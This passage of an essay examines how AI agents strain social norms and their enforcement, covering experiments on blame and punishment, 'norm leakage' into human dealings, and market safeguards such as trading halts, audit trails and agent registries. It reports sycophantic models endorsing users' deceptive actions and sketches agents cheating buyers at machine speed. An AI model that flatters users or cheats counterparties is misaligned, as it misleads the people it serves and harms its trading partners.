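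Workers who said they had not used the model gained little by saying so. People destroyed 11.5% of these workers' bonuses, compared with 9.7% when the records showed that a worker hadn't used it. Niszczota and Grützner see this difference as suspicion of honest workers. The difference is statistically significant in their main analysis, but it is less than two percentage points, and participants who saw many cases of AI use in a row may have become unusually suspicious.

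People care less about the machine when it only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and splitting them with a charity, 60 for themselves and 40 for the charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 points on punishing them, and each point spent took three points from the decision-maker.

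They spent an average of 5.4 points on a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice. They spent 4.3 if the advice had been to be selfish, and 6.1 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the AI or a person had written the advice made practically no difference. After selfish advice, for example, they spent 4.33 points when it came from the AI and 4.35 when it came from a person.

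Following an AI's selfish advice reduced a person's punishment by about a fifth, but following a human's selfish advice reduced it too. Participants held decision-makers more responsible when the advice had come from an AI, but didn't punish them more. This is mildly reassuring about norms, because people still judged the conduct. But the decision-makers all knew what they were choosing. Someone who gives an agent a vague goal may not know what it will do, and so could have a better excuse.

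### Punishing the machine

When nobody clearly chose the harmful act, people may want to punish the AI itself. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on this wish, including work by Lima and colleagues in which participants held an AI moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish it. But the same participants were mostly unwilling to give an AI the property or independence that a punishment could take away. They also doubted that punishing the AI would achieve deterrence or retribution, and thought punishment could at most reform it.

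People sometimes punish a machine for treating them unfairly before they have thought about whether punishing it makes sense. In a study by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. The participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that no one has answered for the harm, whether or not the law punishes somebody. Some legal scholars would make a designated person liable for each AI. The liability would then fall on someone who can change the system, but victims might still be unsatisfied. The legal scholar Mulligan argues that people can't simply decide to take satisfaction from punishing a substitute. Punishing the AI directly could be worse for enforcement if it let the company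 escape liability. Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer, but a ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for those on its website.

Nobody knows how large this gap is, because few researchers have asked people which punishments would satisfy them. If victims mainly want someone to be sorry, an agent's fluent apology might calm them and leave the agent's owner with no reason to change anything.

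### Two kinds of reader

Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer machine-written descriptions, so someone who writes without a machine may be at a disadvantage when the judge is a model rather than a person. A job applicant who writes her own letter may be left off the shortlist if an employer's AI agent draws it up. If she uses a model, she may get past the agent, but the manager may then think less of her for it.

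Niszczota and Grützner's results suggest that some managers would. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which people who used AI-suggested replies seemed less socially attractive to their conversation partners. Applicants then have a reason to use a model and keep quiet about it. As more of them do, a careful letter stops being evidence of effort, and an applicant who truthfully says she wrote her own becomes harder to believe. Developers could probably reduce the models' preference, but applicants can't tell whether an employer's agent still has it.

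### From machines to people

People who relax their norms in dealings that involve AI could still keep them elsewhere, just as they treat a vending machine differently from a shop assistant without becoming rude to the assistant. Gu and colleagues argue that AI differs from a vending machine because talking to it resembles talking to a person. A user can give orders without a greeting or thanks, and the system answers just as helpfully. They call the spread of such habits to human relationships "norm leakage".

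The best evidence that dealing with AI affects how people treat others afterwards comes from an experiment by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants, which Gu and colleagues summarise. Everyone worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI used more demanding language, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen member of the AI group would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Because the model was the same for everyone, the difference must come from what people believed about their partner.

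Other studies suggest that dealing with AI can affect how people enforce norms and cooperate with each other, as well as their manners. Zhang and colleagues found that people treated unfairly by an AI became less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers. In games with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger found that people who had met defecting bots later cooperated less with humans. Being cheated by a person might well have the same effect, so this is weaker evidence that AI itself is the cause.

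*How Human is AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with about 150 people in which some blamed ChatGPT for poor work and others praised it. They then wrote an email to a subordinate who had skipped a testing step, and those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails. They may just have been in a worse mood, which could pass within a few hours.

AI can also affect human relationships through what it tells people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. When someone wrongs a friend, other friends normally tell them so, and a chatbot that takes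 the user's side can weaken that sanction.

Some evidence points the other way, though none of it is a direct test that found no carry-over. The Americans in the trust game shared with people more than twice as often as with an AI, so they clearly could apply different standards to each. Gu and colleagues themselves expect less carry-over when a conversation with AI feels unlike one with a person, and note that some users may practise patience with AI. AI can also improve how people treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues cite work in which artificial agents reduced people's favouritism towards their own group, and a study in which expressive robots improved conversation among human teammates.

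The danger that people will exploit AI and the danger that they will then treat other people the same way may partly offset each other. People who think of an AI as a mere tool may exploit it freely without treating their friends the same way. People who treat it almost as a person may exploit it less, as the Japanese players did, but any bad habits they pick up would carry over more easily to other people. No study has tested both exploitation and carry-over in the same people.

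### When a habit becomes a norm

Most of these experiments measured behaviour minutes after the encounter with the machine. One found an effect that outlasted the machine's help. According to Yasseri and colleagues, Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles that repeatedly had to pass each other. Drivers normally learned to take turns giving way. Automatic steering assistance inhibited this, even after the researchers switched it off. This was apparently because the drivers had missed the chance to build up reciprocity while the software avoided collisions for them, not because they had been rude to a machine or learned to exploit one.

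There is little evidence over longer periods. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more reported socialising less with real people. The study had no comparison group without AI, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to AI more. Messages between people were becoming shorter and blunter before chatbots arrived, so it is hard to attribute any later change to them.

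Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between behaviour that carries over and a norm that has changed. A new norm also needs shared expectations that people reinforce in one another. If many people in an office became curt, staff might still think curtness wrong and expect it to stop. The norm of courtesy would have changed only if they came to expect curt messages and no longer thought colleagues ought to write more polite ones. None of these experiments measured whether a group's expectations had shifted in this way.

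People can stop a bad habit from becoming a norm by reacting to it. A manager who sends a harsh email after a morning with a chatbot will usually get a cool reply, or hear from someone else that the email was hurtful. But if the subordinate's agent reads the email, summarises it politely and drafts the answer, the manager may never find out how it came across.

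## Can norm enforcement keep pace with AI agents?

A cold reply or a warning to other customers may take days to affect the person who deserves it. That delay does limited harm if the person makes a few deals a day, but an agent can make thousands in the meantime. The number of breaches an offender commits before a sanction takes effect is

breaches = rate of dealing × share of deals that are breaches × delay.

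Suppose every deal breaches a norm and sanctions take three days to arrive. In that time, a human trader who makes ten deals a day commits 30 breaches, while an AI agent that makes ten deals a second commits about 2.6 million (10 × 86,400 × 3). One hundred copies of a slower agent, each making a deal every ten seconds, would together commit as many.

In the condition g ≤ p × L, g was the gain from cheating once. Someone who can cheat N times before losing a reputation compares N × g with p × L. The trader with the $1,900 reputation and a 50% chance of exposure has no reason to cheat if all the breaches together bring in $950 or less. That is about $32 per breach over 30 breaches, or about a twenty-seventh of a cent over 2.6 million. The fraudsters who earned a third of a cent per false ad view would have made about $9,000 from 2.6 million views.

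Speed also helps people catch cheats, because a fast cheat leaves more evidence. If people notice one breach in 10,000, a trader who cheats on ten deals a day can expect to go almost three years before anyone notices. An AI agent that cheats on ten deals a second can expect to be noticed in about 17 minutes. After that, the damage depends on how long people take to trace the agent and stop it.

A sanction would have to take effect within three seconds to hold the fast agent to 30 breaches. People can't react that quickly, so enforcement can keep pace only if software acts for them, the market limits how often agents deal, or each breach is less profitable. Stock exchanges have introduced some of these remedies, but most of the equivalents for AI agents were still proposals as of late 2026.

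### Slowing the market down

During the 2010 flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds. According to the official investigation, the price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Like the NYSE's slow-downs, the pause gave buyers time to return. But the pause applied only to that exchange, and more than two minutes later, Accenture's shares sold for a cent.

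Since 2013, US exchanges have also applied price limits to individual shares. A share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

Trading halts can also cause problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 of these pauses on August 24, 2015, in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds while some of the shares inside them weren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and officials suspended the rule. A common explanation for the falls is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

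A halt also requires a visible sign of trouble. A crash shows up in the price, but if a wholesaler's agent underfilled every sack of flour by 2%, the price would hardly move, so nothing would trigger a halt.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a gentler way to slow trading in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, a trader who is faster by even a millionth of a second can buy at the old price before the seller cancels the offer. Under their proposal, exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them at a single price in an auction. That lead would then help only if the news arrived in the last millionth of a second before an auction, or about one time in 100,000.

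The prices of a future and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index should move together. Between 2005 and 2011, as traders spent heavily on speed, the median time they had to profit from a gap between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per gap hardly changed.

Investors would barely notice waiting a tenth of a second for an auction, yet few exchanges hold repeated auctions throughout the day. Taiwan's stock exchange held one every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

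Frequent auctions reduce the reward for speed, but ten auctions a second would still allow ten breaches a second. If a flour market held one auction an hour and let each agent make one deal in it, an agent could commit at most 72 breaches in three days. Bakers could tolerate an hour's wait for flour, but that would be too long for someone who needs a taxi.

Online shops could slow agents down without affecting human customers if agents had a separate entrance, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call an agent channel. If a malicious program were spreading from agent to agent, a shop could close that channel and keep serving people. To attract agents to the channel, it could offer them a simpler interface and let them make more requests than on its ordinary pages. Chan and colleagues warned that shops might have to set up these channels before agents learned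 to use human interfaces well. Most agent orders in Forter's network already go through stores' ordinary pages, so shops may have missed the easiest time to do this.

### A record of every order

Surveillance can shorten the delay, and the largest example is the US consolidated audit trail. For decades, the SEC asked brokers for trading records on blue paper forms and later on electronic ones. Exchanges kept their own records, but combining them was slow and prone to error. Twenty days after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a single record that would follow each order in US shares and options from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

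The plan the SEC approved in 2016 projected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated the annual cost at $55.8 million, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million.

That is still only about $1.60 per million events. At that price, recording the fast agent's 2.6 million deals would cost roughly $40, even if each deal took ten records. Costs don't have to rise with volume. Cloud computing fees were almost the same in 2024 as in 2022, although the number of events had grown by 41%, according to figures the system's operators gave the SEC.

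Recording orders doesn't guarantee quick sanctions, however. Brokers have until the next morning to report a day's orders, so an algorithm that committed ten breaches a second could commit 234,000 in one trading day before any report was due. Exchanges monitor their own trading as it happens, but investigators mainly use the combined record afterwards. A prosecution can then take years, as Navinder Sarao's did.

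Concerns about cost and privacy have made the audit trail less useful for quick enforcement. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to relax processing deadlines and delete data more than three years old. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) puts the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

The original plan would also have stored customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC has since let the exchanges leave these out and delete those already collected. This reduces what a thief could steal from the audit trail, but investigators who notice a suspicious order still need the extra step of using older systems, including the electronic blue forms, to identify the customer.

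### Stopping an agent before judging it

The number of breaches depends on how soon somebody stops the agent. The verdict can come later, and it usually has to, because few cases of suspected cheating can be judged fairly in three seconds. Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight based on this principle. In the first, AI overseers watch a market in real time and flag suspicious deals. In the second, automated adjudicators can freeze an account or a payment while they collect evidence. In the third, people handle only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

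Software could enforce wrong judgments as fast as correct ones. Suppose a market handles a million deals a day, of which 100 are breaches. If the overseers catch 90% of the breaches and wrongly flag one honest deal in 10,000, they freeze 90 dishonest deals and about 100 honest ones, so more than half of the freezes affect innocent traders.

If a person needs 15 minutes to review each freeze, six people working eight-hour days could review them all. With a hundred times as many deals, the market would need about 600 reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues would let software settle most cases, which saves those wages but leaves many innocent traders without a human review.

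A short freeze does much less damage than expulsion, so a market could reasonably let software impose freezes but require a person to decide on expulsions. Even short freezes invite abuse, because a competitor could report an honest seller just before a busy weekend. Escalating penalties for false reports, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, would limit this abuse.

A market can also reduce what a cheat gains from each breach. Chan and colleagues recommend rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, much as exchanges cancelled absurd trades after the flash crash. They note that rollbacks and tools for overseeing agents are useful even if few people adopt them, whereas an agent's ID helps only if others recognise it.

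Holding back payment makes a rollback easier. If a marketplace holds each payment for three days and cheating is discovered within that time, the buyer gets a refund and the cheat earns nothing, however many deals it made. A seller with sales of $1,000 a day would have $3,000 on hold at any time. At 10% interest a year, that costs about 82 cents a day, less than a tenth of a percent of sales. The delay might be much harder on a small seller who can't borrow. A rollback also can't undo what an agent's owner has learned from a competitor's private price list.

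### A number plate for agents

Freezing an agent achieves little if its operator can start another one. Chan and colleagues therefore want to link agents to people or companies that courts can reach. Someone verifies the operator's identity, then links it to the agent or its actions. The identity can stay private until it's needed, as a car's number plate doesn't show the owner's name.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for registering AI agents. It came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An operator registers an agent with an independent registry, which issues an identifier and records who is legally responsible for the agent. The registry also keeps a profile that lists the AI model behind the agent, the tests that model has been through, whom the agent acts for and what it may do on their behalf.

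Suppose a baker's agent buys flour from a wholesaler's agent. For a small order, the baker's agent might check only that the seller has an identifier. For a large one, it could ask for proof that the seller's agent has authority to sign the contract. If the sacks arrive underfilled, the baker can use legal process to make the registry release the wholesaler's name, then sue. The wholesaler can replace its agent, but the new one will be traceable to the same company. This traceability raises c, the cost of a fresh start, which limited the deterrent in g ≤ p × min(L, c).

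Protecting privacy makes gossip harder here. The workshop called its identifiers "pairwise", which usually means that each trading partner sees a different one. Strangers then can't follow an agent from deal to deal, but two bakers with underfilled sacks also couldn't tell that the same wholesaler had cheated them both, unless they learned it from the registry.

Another problem is that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and a single agent today is often several running programs based on more than one model (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). The workshop wanted the registry to track an agent's ancestry and authority through such changes, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

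The registry would itself become a valuable target. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth robbing, and that thieves could steal IDs. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to drive adoption, perhaps by extending existing sign-in accounts such as Google's. This would be convenient, but it could let a few large companies decide whose agents may trade.

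A buyer could learn more from a certificate of good behaviour than from an identifier, if the certifier is honest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance, similar to those for human professionals. Licences that involve real tests cost money, and a large company can spread that cost over millions of deals. For the trader whose reputation brings in $100 a week, a $1,000 test would take ten weeks of that income.

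### Operators who never register

Nobody can use an ID to trace an agent whose operator never applied for one. The workshop's design makes checks optional, so an unregistered agent could deal with anyone who didn't ask for an ID. Tomašev and colleagues note that governments could ban deals with unregistered agents. A shop that also serves people would still have trouble enforcing the ban, because an agent could pose as a human customer. People might then have to prove that they aren't agents.

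A few choke points may be easier to control. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should provide information beyond an ID before they open a bank account, rent AI chips or make biological materials. An agent that can't get a bank account might use cryptocurrency instead, so they also suggest that developers train agents not to use it unless a person explicitly tells them to. But an operator who wants to evade the rules can choose a model without that training.

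An agent may also be registered to someone with no assets, such as a shell company. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make an agent answerable. The law could hold a registered person or company liable for everything the agent does, though few legal systems go that far. Or it could treat the agent as a legal person that others can sue, provided the agent has assets a court can seize.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues for the second approach. It proposes companies called A-corps, which would hold the money and computing power their agents use. Every agent needs computing power, whatever its goals, so a court that can confiscate it has leverage over the agent. This works only for agents that keep their resources inside an A-corp. Hadfield and colleagues add that owners might use A-corps to avoid liability, and that existing law may be enough.

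By August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a law of this kind proposed by President Javier Milei, and Delaware had introduced one for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield and colleagues say the workshop's ID system could begin without new laws, because existing technical standards support many of its parts. Still, they describe current efforts as early-stage. The ERC-8004 registry gives agents ID numbers, but anyone with a blockchain account can get one without naming a legally responsible person.

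### Rulings for doubtful cases

Even a fast overseer with a perfect register needs to know what counts as a breach. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes new bodies to classify conduct, called Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards and produce examples of acceptable conduct for training agents. AI companies would not choose the members. Agents could also ask the institution for a ruling on unclear cases before acting.

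In one of the essay's examples, an official urges a shop to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could adopt a general rule that members' agents must ignore political pressure, and most agents could apply it without help. The decision is harder if the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, because the agent needs to know whether a court has agreed and how serious the practices are. The agent could ask a jury or, when there is no time, use software that predicts what a jury would decide. Juries would regularly decide real cases to keep the predictions accurate.

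The essay also proposes that agents act on these rulings by refusing to deal with offenders. If agents replace people as trading partners and never refuse anyone, people will have less reason to behave well.

Using software to predict verdicts would be fast, but it would produce many mistakes. If the software matches real juries' verdicts 95% of the time and agents ask it about 10,000 doubtful cases a day, it gives 500 wrong answers a day. It may also repeat the same mistake in every similar case until someone appeals, whereas a jury's mistake affects only one case. An appeal can then correct all future answers at once, so quick appeals matter as much as initial accuracy.

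An institution that tells thousands of agents whom to avoid would also have great power. A retailers' association run by its largest members could find reasons to shun a new competitor. The essay proposes keeping membership voluntary for most matters and leaving the rest to democratic law. But voluntary associations can adopt conflicting rules, and in Hadfield and Weingast's model sanctions work only if people share one set of labels. By late 2026 these institutions were still a research proposal.

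### Keeping agents' money separate

Mistakes would matter less if problems among agents couldn't easily spread to people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. *Governing AI Economic Agency* similarly describes the boundary between the agent and human economies as a set of gates, and proposes regulating each one separately. Whether an agent could pass through a gate would depend on the agent's properties, so it might be allowed to do one thing but not another.

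Exchange limits would cap a cheat's total gain, however fast it traded. If an agent can turn at most $300 a day into ordinary money, its operator can take out $900 in the three days before a sanction takes effect. That is less than the $950 that would make cheating worthwhile for the trader with the $1,900 reputation. But an operator with two agents can take out $1,800, so the limit has to apply to the person behind the agents, which requires some form of ID.

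The same limit would hold back an honest seller whose sales jumped one week. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents have to buy things for people. Whoever controls the exchange would also decide which businesses could grow. Tomašev's team recommends starting with small trials, such as agents that manage a university's energy use or a city's delivery vehicles.

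### Several authorities or one

Each of these remedies needs somebody to run it. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He rejects Hobbes's solution of a single sovereign and prefers dividing powers among institutions, as in financial markets. He judges an arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

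*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, similarly warns that dealings between different organisations' agents can go wrong in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. If a wholesaler's agent on one platform cheats a baker's agent on another, each platform can examine its own records and find nothing wrong. The baker needs a court or arbitrator that can demand both sets of records.

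Dividing powers can also cause problems. The baker may not know where to complain, and each institution can blame another. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, a statement from SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, blames the shared governance of the consolidated audit trail (CAT) for insular decisions and large cost overruns. SIFMA's members help pay for the system, so they have an interest in changing it, but the budgets support the complaint about cost.

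In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress, rather than the industry, would fund it. The proposal fits Baronchelli's idea of separate powers, because the SEC would keep the records while exchanges still halted trading and courts still judged offenders. It would also give a single government agency control over a record of every order in the American stock market. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment.
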